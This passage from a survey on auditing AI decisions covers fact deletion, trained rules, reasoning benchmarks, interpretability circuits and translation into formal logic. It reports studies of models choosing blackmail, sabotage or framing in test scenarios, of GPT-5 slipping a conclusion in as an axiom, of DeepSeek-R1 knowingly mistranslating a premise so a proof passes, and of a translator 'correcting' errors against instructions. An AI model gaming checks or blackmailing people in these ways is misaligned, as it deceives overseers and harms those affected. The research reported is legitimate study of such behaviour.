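In FULL, for example, the model can look up the entry (United States, Capital) → Washington, D.C. and answer correctly. For DEL-ON, the researchers delete this entry, along with any that state the same fact under other names for the country or the relation. But one of their databases also contains (Government of United States, Seat of Government) → Washington, D.C. The deletion procedure treats this as a different fact and leaves it in place, so the search returns it and the model still answers "Washington, D.C." In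 DEL-OFF, the model has only its weights. If it fails there, as it did for almost every fact in the audit, then L = 0 and R = 1, meaning that the model recovered the answer through the database.

In another database, the closest remaining entry is (United States, Largest City) → New York City, and the model names New York City as the capital. Both L and R are then 0, so the audit counts the fact as forgotten, but a user would still receive a false answer based on a real database entry.

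#### The results

The audit covered 12,228 deletions, which came from 2,038 facts with six phrasings of the question for each. The researchers took 100 of the facts from the released Wikipedia database and the rest from twelve small databases that they built about countries, politicians and sports. With look-ups off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 14 times. With look-ups on, the results depended on what else the database contained:

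| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, look-ups on |
|---|---|---|
| Released Wikipedia database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| One entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar entries with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Other entries with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

Nearly all the answers that survived deletion depended on look-ups that returned neighbouring entries. Raeesi and Roed conclude that whether a deletion works depends more on the database administrator than on the model. They suggest also deleting entries that closely resemble the target, or storing alternative names as pointers to a single record. At the benefits office, deleting similar entries could wrongly remove another programme's deadline.

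The results behind these averages differ widely. On direct questions about countries, using the database with several entries for the same answer, the model still gave 46% of the deleted answers. With the corresponding database about politicians it gave almost none, but it could hardly answer anything from that database even before the deletions.

#### What the low starting accuracy means

The model answered only about 33% to 46% of the questions correctly when the facts were still in the database. The 13.6% that survived is therefore about two fifths of what the system could answer before, since its starting accuracy was 33%. With the released database, only about 1.5% of the correct answers survived. But that figure comes from four surviving answers out of 600, and Raeesi and Roed leave a test on the full 54.6 million triples to future work.

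The low starting accuracy also weakens the leakage result. If the model often answers a question wrongly even when the fact is available, a wrong answer with look-ups off is poor evidence that the weights don't contain the fact. Almost a quarter of the deletions came from three databases where the model scored close to zero in every state.

Exact matching may also miss some leakage, because it does not count a longer answer that contains the right words. For one set of prompts about countries, the measured leakage was zero, but the model's answers with look-ups off contained on average 18% of the words in the correct answers, though some of these may have been common words or guesses. The audit also did not test an ordinary model of the same size, so it does not show how often such a model would give exact answers from memory. The 0.11% is therefore good evidence that the model rarely states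 a deleted fact when asked directly, but weaker evidence that the fact is absent from its weights.

The software settings may have increased the number of answers recovered through the database. When no entry reached the similarity threshold, the audit's software returned the closest one anyway. A system that returned "unknown" in these cases might recover fewer deleted facts and give fewer answers like "New York City", but the audit did not test this.

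### Searching with a vector instead of words

A query made of an entity and a relation is easy to read, but many facts don't fit that form. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a continuous query. When the model needs a fact, it writes a single marker, and the software searches for the stored vector closest to the one the network computed at that position. Each stored vector comes with a short text and a link to its source document. The software inserts the text stored with the closest vector into the answer.

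To train the search, another model writes a question for each fact in the training text, such as "When was Napoleon born?" Training moves the vector at the marker closer to the vector for the question about that fact and further from the vectors for other questions. As before, the inserted text does not count towards the loss. The trained model searches without writing a question.

Feldman and colleagues also trained a version that writes out its queries, which allows a direct test of how much performance is lost by making them readable. The table compares models with 360 million weights, all trained on text from Wikipedia and the wider web. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and SimpleQA consists of difficult questions with short answers.

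| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary with RAG | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
| Look-ups with written questions | 15.4% | 43.2% | 7.5% | 38.5% |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 86.5% |
| Co-LMLM, store off | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 33.3% |

Co-LMLM scores slightly higher on SimpleQA than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model from 2025. The version that writes its queries as questions people can read did worse than Co-LMLM on every test and took about 13 times as long to form each query.

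Feldman and colleagues conclude from Co-LMLM's results with its store off that factual knowledge has moved out of the weights. The comparison with the ordinary model only partly supports this. Without its store, Co-LMLM scored half as well as the ordinary model on TriviaQA and two thirds as well on T-REx, but almost as well on PopQA. Models without look-ups scored between 15% and 24% on PopQA across a wide range of sizes, so many of the PopQA answers may be guesses.

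#### What an auditor can still read

An auditor can see where the model searched, what text it retrieved and which document the text came from, but not what the model was searching for. When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, Co-LMLM retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then a description of a photography magazine. The researchers think it focused on the word "Photo". If the query had been written text, such as "The Photo, Director", an auditor could have seen whether the query itself was wrong or the search had returned the wrong entry.

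The stored text can also be hard to interpret by itself. An entry might contain only "30 days", and the official would have to open the source document to learn which deadline it refers to. Deletion still worked on the TOFU benchmark, where the researchers knew which entries to remove. But an office would have to find every entry that states the old limit, without entity and relation names to search by. The largest store in the study has 2.2 billion entries.

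### What stays in the weights

Both designs leave language and common knowledge in the weights, along with some specific facts, because the programs that annotate the training text miss some of them. In a check of 25 Wikipedia documents, Co-LMLM's annotators missed 19 of 723 facts (2.6%). If that rate applied to each mention, a fact that appears 100 times in the training text could be missed two or three times. Co-LMLM can also answer from its weights if it finds no sufficiently similar entry.

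The weights also determine when the model looks something up, and failing to do so correctly is a common source of errors. Asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*, Co-LMLM looked up the film's year, genre and director but never its screenwriter. When Feldman and colleagues forced a look-up before the answer, the store returned the right name. Forcing one for every PopQA question corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong. In a sample of 45 wrong answers, the search returned the wrong text in 32 cases and was missing or misdirected in 12. In the remaining case, the model retrieved the correct answer but did not state it.

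Reasoning also stays in the weights. Zhao and colleagues found that their models did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of language understanding and common sense. But the largest scored 37.8%, and guessing would score 30.7%, so we can learn little from these tests about how well such small models reason. In the benefits office, an official could check the limit and the waiver in the database, but no entry would show how the model combined them.

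## Rules given to the model as text

An office that wants its model to combine the limit and the waiver correctly can write the combination down as a rule and put it in the prompt for every case. Alternatively, a developer can use the rule in training, and the model will later answer without the rule in its prompt. An auditor can learn much more about a rule in the prompt than about one used in training.

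### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the weights

An official can test a rule in the prompt by replacing it with a different rule and checking whether the model's output changes. If the model instead learned the rule in training, editing the published document has no effect until the developer retrains the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both train models on written principles. OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, teaches models to recall the company's safety policies, which are not in the prompt, and reason about them before answering. Anthropic uses a long document about the character of its Claude models. This document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), states that "its content directly shapes Claude's behavior".

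Experiments at Anthropic suggest that the connection is less direct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do such things, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma worked at least as well, with far less text.

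Training on situations like those in the test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training. It had apparently learned something narrower than the principle its developers intended.

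The text that shapes a model in training can also differ from the text the company publishes. To get better examples, the researchers added instructions to the prompt while Claude wrote its responses, and deleted them before training on those responses. In one variant, they put an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses in the training data, and misbehaviour fell further. Someone who read only that instruction would have predicted the opposite. For the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of about 1%.

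A model might also learn to recite a document without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and found that the models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and resorted to blackmail less often. They conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalised the content. However, further reinforcement learning improved recall but not the answers to open questions. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself. An accurate quotation from the constitution is therefore weak evidence that the model applies it. An auditor can still use the published text as a standard for judging what the model does.

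### Right decisions with incomplete grounds

A rule in the prompt is easier to test, but a correct decision does not show that the model applied it properly. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the late application, in which two responses correctly reject a claim. The first rejects it because the claimant missed a deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The second recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because it is not covered. A test that scored only the decisions would mark both as correct, but a model that reasoned like the first response could wrongly reject a covered claim from someone with a waiver.

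The researchers call the stated rules, evidence and judgments that justify a decision its warrant. To find out how often correct decisions have incomplete warrants, they wrote 904 prompts about policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions. Six open models answered each prompt 16 times, which produced 86,784 responses. A language model that could not see the reference answers then listed the claims in each response, and an ordinary program ran five checks on them:

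- **Rule use:** each judgment relies on the right rules.
- **Condition:** the response states every required judgment and gets it right.
- **Evidence:** the supplied facts support those judgments.
- **Aggregation:** the response covers all the required conditions and combines them as the rules prescribe.
- **Outcome:** the final decision is correct.

A warrant is complete only if the response passes all five. The table's last column gives the share of correct decisions with incomplete warrants.

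| Model | Correct decisions | Complete warrants | Incomplete among correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion weights | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 70 billion | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% |
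| Average | 69.4% | 45.2% | 40.2% |

The larger model in each family did better, and the leading commercial models, which the researchers did not test in this way, might do better still. Explicitly asking for every condition, rule and piece of evidence in the prompt reduced the average share of incomplete warrants by only 2.0 percentage points for answers in prose and 1.3 points for answers in structured fields.

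#### What an incomplete warrant means

The 40.2% includes responses that give a sufficient proof but not a complete warrant, so it is not an error rate. Suppose the benefits office must refuse an applicant because her income is too high. A response that says only this has justified the refusal, but it would fail if the reference also required a judgment about the waiver. The response that relied on the waived deadline would also fail, but because its reasoning is wrong. Dropping the aggregation check lowers the figure to 35.7% but does not separate the two kinds of failure, because responses that leave out a required judgment also fail the condition check.

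The automatic labels appear fairly reliable. Three experts reviewed a sample of responses, and their combined judgments matched the labels for 87% of them. Using the experts' labels instead changed the share of incomplete warrants by less than 2 percentage points on each task.

Automatic reviewers struggled to detect incomplete warrants. The researchers tested how well 18 existing evaluators, most of them language models, could tell complete from incomplete warrants for correct decisions. The best reached an AUROC of 57.26%, where chance is 50%. A 9-billion-parameter model reached 69.24% when the researchers trained it on their warrant labels, and 58.87% when they trained it only to recognise correct decisions. At the threshold they tested, the model trained on warrant labels caught only a third of the incomplete warrants and wrongly flagged about 16% of the complete ones. An office could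 use it to choose cases for review but not to certify them.

Even a complete warrant would not show why the model decided as it did, because it is still a written rationale. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers raised a probability in a scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the increase in 92–97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Conversely, a model might have taken the waiver into account without mentioning it. RGDT-Bench tests whether someone could defend the decision on the stated grounds, which matters to an applicant preparing an appeal, but not which grounds produced it.

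### Spelling out how the rules fit together

If models misapply a policy because its structure is hard to work out from prose, spelling that structure out might help. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RuleSafe-VL* with content moderation, where platforms decide whether to allow posts that combine images and text. They broke public policies from companies such as Meta and YouTube into 93 basic rules and labelled 92 relations between them. In an override, for example, one rule cancels another's usual effect, as the waiver does with the deadline.

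In one task, the models had to judge whether they had enough information to decide a case. A platform might allow a graphic image in medical education but not for shock value, so if the purpose is unknown, the model should defer the decision. The basic prompt already contained the policy text. When the researchers added the separate rules and their relations, scores changed by between −3.8 and +5.5 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.4's score fell, and the best result with the added rules was 66.9, while human experts scored 88.9 on a sample of the same task. Laying out the policy's structure therefore did little to help models apply it. The experiment can't show whether supplying the policy itself helps, because every version of the prompt included it.

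The models also had trouble identifying that structure themselves. When they had to label how rules relate to one another, the best model scored 64.8, while the experts scored 86.7. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for moderation, scored highest at recognising prohibited or restricted content, at 83.7, but scored zero on overrides. A benefits model with the same weakness would reliably detect that an application was late but miss that a waiver cancels the penalty.

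In another task, models and experts made decisions about the same post for different audiences and purposes. No model got every version right for more than 35.4% of posts, while the experts did so for 84.2%. This tests rule use better than single decisions do, because a model that always gives the usual answer for a kind of image will fail when the purpose changes.

### A near-perfect score from a user name

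A system can also appear to have learned a policy on a test when it has learned something much simpler. In *Governed Deduction*, Shu and Lin (2026) studied premise authorisation, which is whether a system may use a piece of information at a particular step. At the benefits office, an applicant's medical record might be in the file and relevant to her disability claim, but the rules might forbid using it to decide whether she filed on time.

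The researchers built 4,461 pairs of database requests. The two requests in each pair had the same query and access policy but came from different users, and the policy permitted only one of them to run the query. A classifier given the query, policy and user predicted whether a request was permitted with 99.19% accuracy on held-out cases. Without a further check, this accuracy would have looked like strong evidence that the classifier had learned to apply the policy.

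However, a second classifier that was given only the attempted request, including the user's name, scored 100%. Every permitted request came from User_1, and every forbidden one came from User_2, User_3 or User_4. When the researchers shuffled the names separately for each policy, both classifiers fell to exactly 50%, because they now predicted "permitted" every time. A program that applied the policy directly still got every case right, so the task was still solvable after the shuffling.

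These classifiers were simple linear formulas over words and word pairs, with no obvious way to match a name in a request to the same name in a policy. The drop to 50% therefore doesn't show whether a language model could do the task. If every waiver in the office's test cases came from the same branch, a model could score perfectly by learning the branch's name. An auditor could detect this by checking how well the model does when its input leaves out the rule or the relevant facts.

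*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) reports a similar result but interprets it more cautiously. The model was trained on pairs of cases that differ in one condition. It answered both cases in a pair correctly 98.7% of the time, compared with 30% for the baseline, and correctly combined an exception with a threshold 73% of the time. The researchers decline to call this rule-following because the model, though it responds to the relevant facts, might have learned a procedure for this type of question that doesn't depend on the supplied rule. The benefits office could test for that by keeping the facts fixed and changing the rule, including to versions that no real office uses.

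### Applying a rule or fitting its results

Before these benchmarks existed, researchers were already asking what would count as evidence that a network applies a rule. *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022) describes the usual argument, which is that if a rule describes a task and a model succeeds at the task, the model has internalised the rule. This argument only works if the model would have failed without the rule, and researchers rarely have evidence for that.

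Some researchers call a rule abstract if it does not refer to specific inputs. "Map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*" and "map any input to itself" give the same results in a system that only receives *a* and *b*, but only the second is abstract. To tell the two kinds apart, they trained T5, an early Google model, using different words for each class of answer, then swapped the words between classes in the test. T5 did worse on the swapped words than on new ones, which suggests that it had partly learned which words went with which answer.

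In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) also looked inside the network. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on patterns of three arbitrary words. The third word repeats the first in an ABA pattern, such as "cup sun cup", and the second in an ABB pattern, such as "cup sun sun". The model saw one complete pattern and the first two words of another, and had to supply the third word.

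In some training sets, any word could appear in either role. In others, some or all of the words appeared only as A or only as B, so the model could learn each word's role and ignore the relation between the words. Models trained on either kind of set scored close to 100% on new examples like those in their training data.

To tell them apart, the researchers averaged the internal values at the third word over many ABA examples, and did the same for ABB. They then edited the values z for an ABA example at every layer:

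z → z − average for ABA + average for ABB

If the network represents the role of the third word separately from the word itself, this edit should make it give the ABB answer. The edit did so in 98% of cases in the network trained on words that could take either role, and in almost none in the network trained on words with fixed roles, although the two networks were nearly equally accurate. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the models trained on fixed roles also failed when the researchers reversed the roles, but models with larger vocabularies did not.

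The network's design mattered less than the variety of its training data. With two rules and 100 words, the edit changed 5% of answers, but with ten rules it changed 95%. Some models with small vocabularies first learned a solution that the edit could not change, and developed a role representation only after much more training. A version with no attention mechanism also developed one. The edit is better at confirming that a network represents a rule than at showing that it doesn't, because the network could represent the rule in a form or place that the edit misses.

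### Following a rule through the layers

The pattern task comes from earlier research on a much larger model that its developers had trained on ordinary text. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which completed 95% of the patterns correctly after two examples. They used activation patching to look for the attention heads responsible, and found three stages:

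1. In early layers, some heads record the role of a word (A or B) by comparing it with the other words in its example.
2. In middle layers, other heads use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. In later layers, a third group finds the word that has this role in the unfinished pattern and copies it.

The main experiment used pairs of examples like "sun cup sun" and "cup sun sun". The last word is the same, but it repeats the first word in one case and the second in the other. If copying a head's output between the two changes the answer, the head must carry information about the pattern and not just about the word "sun". The researchers measured the effect as

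s = [f<sub>patched</sub>(y′) − f<sub>patched</sub>(y)] − [f<sub>original</sub>(y′) − f<sub>original</sub>(y)]

where f is the model's score for an answer, y is the answer under the original rule, and y′ is the answer under the other one. If the model originally preferred y by 4 points and preferred y′ by 2 after the patch, s would be 2 − (−4) = 6. A second experiment kept the rule and swapped the words in the unfinished pattern, which identified the heads that copy the answer. Removing heads from the network also supported the account.

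*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) found the same stages in three smaller models, including when they mostly failed at the task. After a single example, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights completed only 17% of ABA patterns. When Wessel copied in the outputs of the relevant heads from a prompt with ten examples, it completed 88%. With no examples, copying the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while copying those of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. An auditor who finds the components for a rule therefore can't conclude that the model will follow it, since Gemma had them and still gave the wrong answer most of the time.

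The rule information was only partly independent of the words used. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the middle-stage heads worked equally well when their outputs came from examples with completely different words. Different words reduced the effect by about a third in Gemma and about half in the Qwen model. Networks can carry out the same rule in different ways. The small models that Li and Webb trained had the first stage but replaced the other two with a gradual transformation of the internal values. An auditor therefore can't assume that a circuit found in one model describes another.

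#### Conditional rules and chains of deduction

*Test, then Route* (2026) studies prompts that contain a rule of the form "if P, then A, else B", which is closer to a benefits rule than repeated words are. In the models it examined, one group of layers tests whether the condition holds, and this step generalises across languages, kinds of condition and answer labels. The step that selects the action, however, is tied to particular words and would not carry over if "refuse" were changed to "decline". An auditor who had found the components that turn "late" into "refuse" might have to find them again after the office reworded its instructions.

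Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) examined longer reasoning in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. Five models with 4 to 30 billion weights wrote out each step. A typical problem represented facts as letters and gave numbered rules for deriving more letters. The models were least certain about which fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply, so the researchers looked for the attention heads behind these three decisions.

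They patched in both directions between a normal prompt and one with a changed fact or rule. As Van Dort and Heuss did with citations, they copied the values of a set of heads from the normal run into the changed run and measured how much of the difference between the runs this restored. If the share is large, those heads are nearly sufficient for the choice. They also copied the heads' values from the changed run into the normal one. If little of the normal behaviour remains, those heads are also necessary. Both tests are useful because a head can carry enough information to change the answer while other heads carry the same information as a backup. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) switches heads off for the same reason.

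About 3% of the heads restored nearly all of the difference for choosing a fact or a rule, and 60–85% of it for deciding whether to stop adding facts. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were harder to identify. Many carried overlapping information, so removing the most important ones often had little effect. An auditor might identify where a model chose the deadline rule but struggle to show how it read the waiver letter.

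The researchers also switched off the most important heads for all three decisions. The models then took almost no correct steps on the artificial problems, while switching off the same number of random heads did much less damage. The models still wrote their incorrect steps in the expected format, with facts and rule numbers in the right places, so a reviewer who checked only that each step cited a rule could miss the failure.

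These heads do more than apply rules, since removing them also hurt performance on general-knowledge questions. Setting a head's output to zero may have caused part of that damage, because it can create internal values that never occurred in training. Even before any heads were removed, Llama 3.1 took only about half of the artificial steps correctly, and an 8-billion-weight Qwen model about 65%. *A Implies B* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to models with up to 27 billion weights, again using a simplified logic problem. None of these circuit studies traced a rule that an exception can cancel, the kind the benefits office would most like to see traced.

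### Rules extracted from behaviour

Rule extraction is an easier way to get a readable rule out of a model. The benefits office could run its model on 10,000 old cases and fit a small decision tree to the answers. The resulting rule might be "refuse if more than 30 days late and no waiver", and match 98% of the model's decisions. This summary would be useful and require no access to the weights. But the model might have been using something that usually accompanies lateness, and the other 2% could include the cases in which a caseworker's note changed the outcome.

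*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes similar problems with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one decision. LIME and related methods can mislead when the inputs are correlated, and they can rank the same features differently for equally accurate models. The access-control experiment is an extreme case, because the rule "permit User_1" matched all 8,922 labelled requests. Anyone who extracted that rule from the correct answers would have had a perfect fit and a completely wrong account of the policy. The rule would have described the classifier reasonably well, but only the test with shuffled names could reveal that the classifier had not learned the policy.

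Even a rule based on a known mechanism can be an approximation. In the textbook rule for induction heads, only exact matches with earlier text count. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer network can implement a softer version, which also counts partial matches, and found that trained networks behaved accordingly. Leaving out an optional constant, the probability of a next token m is

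p(m) = Σ<sub>M</sub> e<sup>β(M)</sup> N<sub>M</sub>(m) / Σ<sub>M</sub> e<sup>β(M)</sup> N<sub>M</sub>

M is the set of positions at which an earlier stretch of text matches the current one, N<sub>M</sub> is how often that kind of match occurred, and N<sub>M</sub>(m) is how often m followed it. β(M) is the sum of the weights of the positions in M. Very large weights make exact matches dominate, which gives the textbook rule.

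Suppose there are two positions, each with an invented weight of 2. An exact match then counts e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, and a match at only one position counts e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. If the text contains one exact match, followed by "X", and ten partial matches, all followed by "Y", the textbook rule predicts "X", but the network gives "Y" a probability of about 57%. The rule and the network would agree on most texts, so a comparison of outputs could easily miss the difference. An auditor would have to construct cases in which the proposed rule and its rivals give different answers.

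Interventions provide stronger evidence about what produces a decision, but so far researchers have mostly used them on artificial tasks with few components to trace. Extracted rules can cover the office's real cases, but they only summarize what the model did. To learn whether its model applies the waiver exception, the office's best option for now is probably to vary the rule and the facts separately and compare the decisions with those the written rule requires, though it can test only the combinations it thinks of.

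## Rules translated into logic and run by a program

If a program applies the waiver exception, the office no longer has to infer from test cases whether its rule took effect. An official can read the rule in the form the program used and follow each step from the facts to the decision. But the manual is in English and the applicant's facts are in letters and forms, so a language model usually has to translate both into logic first.

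### Formalise, solve, keep the derivation

Two papers from 2023 introduced this design for general logic problems. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, divided the work into three stages:

1. A language model translates the problem and the question into a formal language.
2. A solver derives the answer.
3. An interpreter turns the result back into ordinary language, using a fixed rule where possible and a language model where not.

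If the solver rejects the translation, for example because of an undefined variable, the model receives the error message and tries again. On five sets of logic problems, this design raised accuracy by an average of 39.2% over asking the model directly and 18.4% over asking it to reason step by step. Pan and colleagues describe the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

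*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had the model translate each problem into logic ten times, ran every translation through a theorem prover and took the most common answer. GPT-4 got 98.3% right this way on ProofWriter, a set of artificial puzzles in short, simple sentences. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural English, it got 72.5% right, about the same as when it reasoned in prose (75.3%). *LINC* also had models write the logic but work out the answer themselves. This didn't seem to help, so the improvement came from the theorem prover.

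The vote makes the record harder to audit, because ten translations can produce the same answer for different reasons. A log with only one of them could misrepresent how the system reached its result.

Many of the remaining errors came from information lost in translation. In one case, one premise said that any person who reads a book gains knowledge, and another said that Harry read *Walden*. The model never wrote down that Harry is a person, so the prover could not conclude that he gained knowledge, and it answered "uncertain". In another case, the model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover could not derive that the man was German. These failures are fairly harmless because the system gives no definite answer. When a rule has an exception, however, lost information can lead to a definite but wrong decision.

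### The benefits rule as a formula

For any application x, the office's rule is

Late(x) ∧ ¬Waiver(x) → Refuse(x)

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "implies". For the application in question, a, both Late(a) and Waiver(a) are true, so the condition on the left fails and the rule gives no ground for refusal.

Strictly, the formula leaves an application's outcome open when it doesn't require refusal, since another rule might require it. A standard theorem prover would answer "uncertain". Other solvers use a logic with defaults, which treats anything they can't derive as false, so they would conclude that the office does not refuse the application.

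This difference matters most when a fact is missing. Suppose the language model misses the letter and passes on only Late(a). The standard prover can't establish ¬Waiver(a), so it again returns "uncertain", and an official would have reason to open the file. The solver with defaults assumes there is no waiver and returns a refusal. An auditor therefore needs to know which kind of logic the system uses.

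Now suppose the model finds the letter but drops the exception when it translates the manual. The solver would then produce this derivation:

1. Late(x) → Refuse(x) (rule)
2. Late(a) (fact)
3. Refuse(a) (from 1 and 2)

Every step is valid and would pass any proof checker, but the office has wrongly refused someone with a waiver. The recorded facts include Waiver(a), but no step uses it. An official could discover the error by changing Waiver(a) to false and rerunning the program, because the decision would stay the same when under the correct rule it would change.

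### What the derivation guarantees

The derivation proves that the refusal follows from the recorded rule and facts, and it fully accounts for the solver's part in the decision. A caseworker's note calling the applicant unreliable could have affected the translation, but the solver could have used it only if it appeared among the formal statements.

The trace still does not show how the language model produced the symbols. According to Marra and colleagues, a guarantee about the formal statements extends to what the user wanted only if the formal rule captures the intended requirement and the model gives each symbol its intended meaning. The shortened rule fails the first condition. The model would fail the second if it set Waiver(a) to true for any letter that mentioned a waiver, including one that denied it. The solver would then apply the correct rule to a false fact. Training can also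 create such mismatches, which researchers call reasoning shortcuts.

An explicit trace makes these errors easier to correct. An official can change a wrong value for Waiver(a) and rerun the solver, whereas editing a model's prose rationale would not change how the model reached its answer.

### Axioms that nobody stated

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) investigated whether models exploit the fact that a proof can be valid even when the translation into logic is unfaithful. The researchers ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 three times on each of 303 logic problems. The models had to express the premises as axioms, statements that a proof assumes, and then prove or disprove the conclusion in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

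When models wrote the axioms and the proof together, 87–99% of their outputs compiled in Lean. The researchers found no sign of systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. With the basic prompt, their "true" and "false" answers were right 94–98% of the time.

The researchers had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, examine 124 wrong answers, and it judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from a faithful translation should not reach a wrong conclusion, so these 95 cases need explaining. Some of the problems had contradictory premises or incorrect labels, and others were ambiguous. In the remaining cases, the judge had probably missed a translation error.

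The researchers then separated the two tasks. The model first wrote the axioms and the statement to be proved. It then received these along with the original text and had to supply a proof without changing the axioms or the statement.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of these, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. A program can detect such additions by comparing the two versions of the file. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, the runs with added axioms took more attempts, which suggests that it resorted to them after failing to find a proof. The model may have done this partly because it could not go back and correct its translation.

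DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first step. In one problem, a premise stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting medals won in a city with medals won at the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that translating the premise as a statement about the Olympics would make the theorem trivial, then translated it that way, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. It answered "true", which matched the dataset's label. The two versions of the file agreed, and the judge missed the mistranslation.

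At the benefits office, comparing the two steps would reveal a model that added Refuse(a) as an axiom, but not one that dropped the waiver exception in the first step, because every later version would contain the same shortened rule. The researchers could count only the mistranslations they noticed, so the study can't show how common the hidden ones are.

### Statements that compile but mean something else

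Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured translation errors more directly in *Beyond Compilation*. They asked models to express 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks in Lean, without proving them. A GPT-5.2 agent that could search Lean's library and read its error messages wrote versions that compiled for 87.2% of the statements. Only 57.7% also passed a check of meaning, which required a score of at least 9 out of 10 from each of two language models. Human reviewers confirmed translation errors in 54 of the 67 that compiled but failed this check.

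Some of the errors would be hard to spot by reading. One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version followed the wording closely, but Lean's library assigns an "inverse" of zero to matrices that have no inverse. A set containing only the zero matrix then satisfies both conditions without containing the identity matrix, so the translated statement is false. A similar error could occur at the benefits office if a software function counts working days when the manual means calendar days.

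Compiler feedback helped the agent produce many more statements that compiled, but a larger share of them had the wrong meaning. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, of which 9 (17%) failed the check of meaning. With access to Lean's error messages, it produced 203, of which 76 (37%) failed. The number of acceptable translations still rose, from 45 to 127. A repair loop like the one in *Logic-LM* could have the same weakness, because an error message shows only that the solver can't process a formula.

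Such a loop can even hide mistakes in the original text. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as leaving out an operation needed to multiply two matrices, and the system corrected it to make the statement compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. Auditors most need a faithful translation where the original is wrong. If a caseworker had miscounted the days, for example, the formal record might contain a correct count that the caseworker never made.

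*FaithformBench* (2026) therefore requires a translation to keep valid reasoning valid and invalid reasoning invalid. These requirements are not sufficient, because a translator could meet both by turning every valid argument into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1", discarding the arguments' content.

#### Newer models and false alarms

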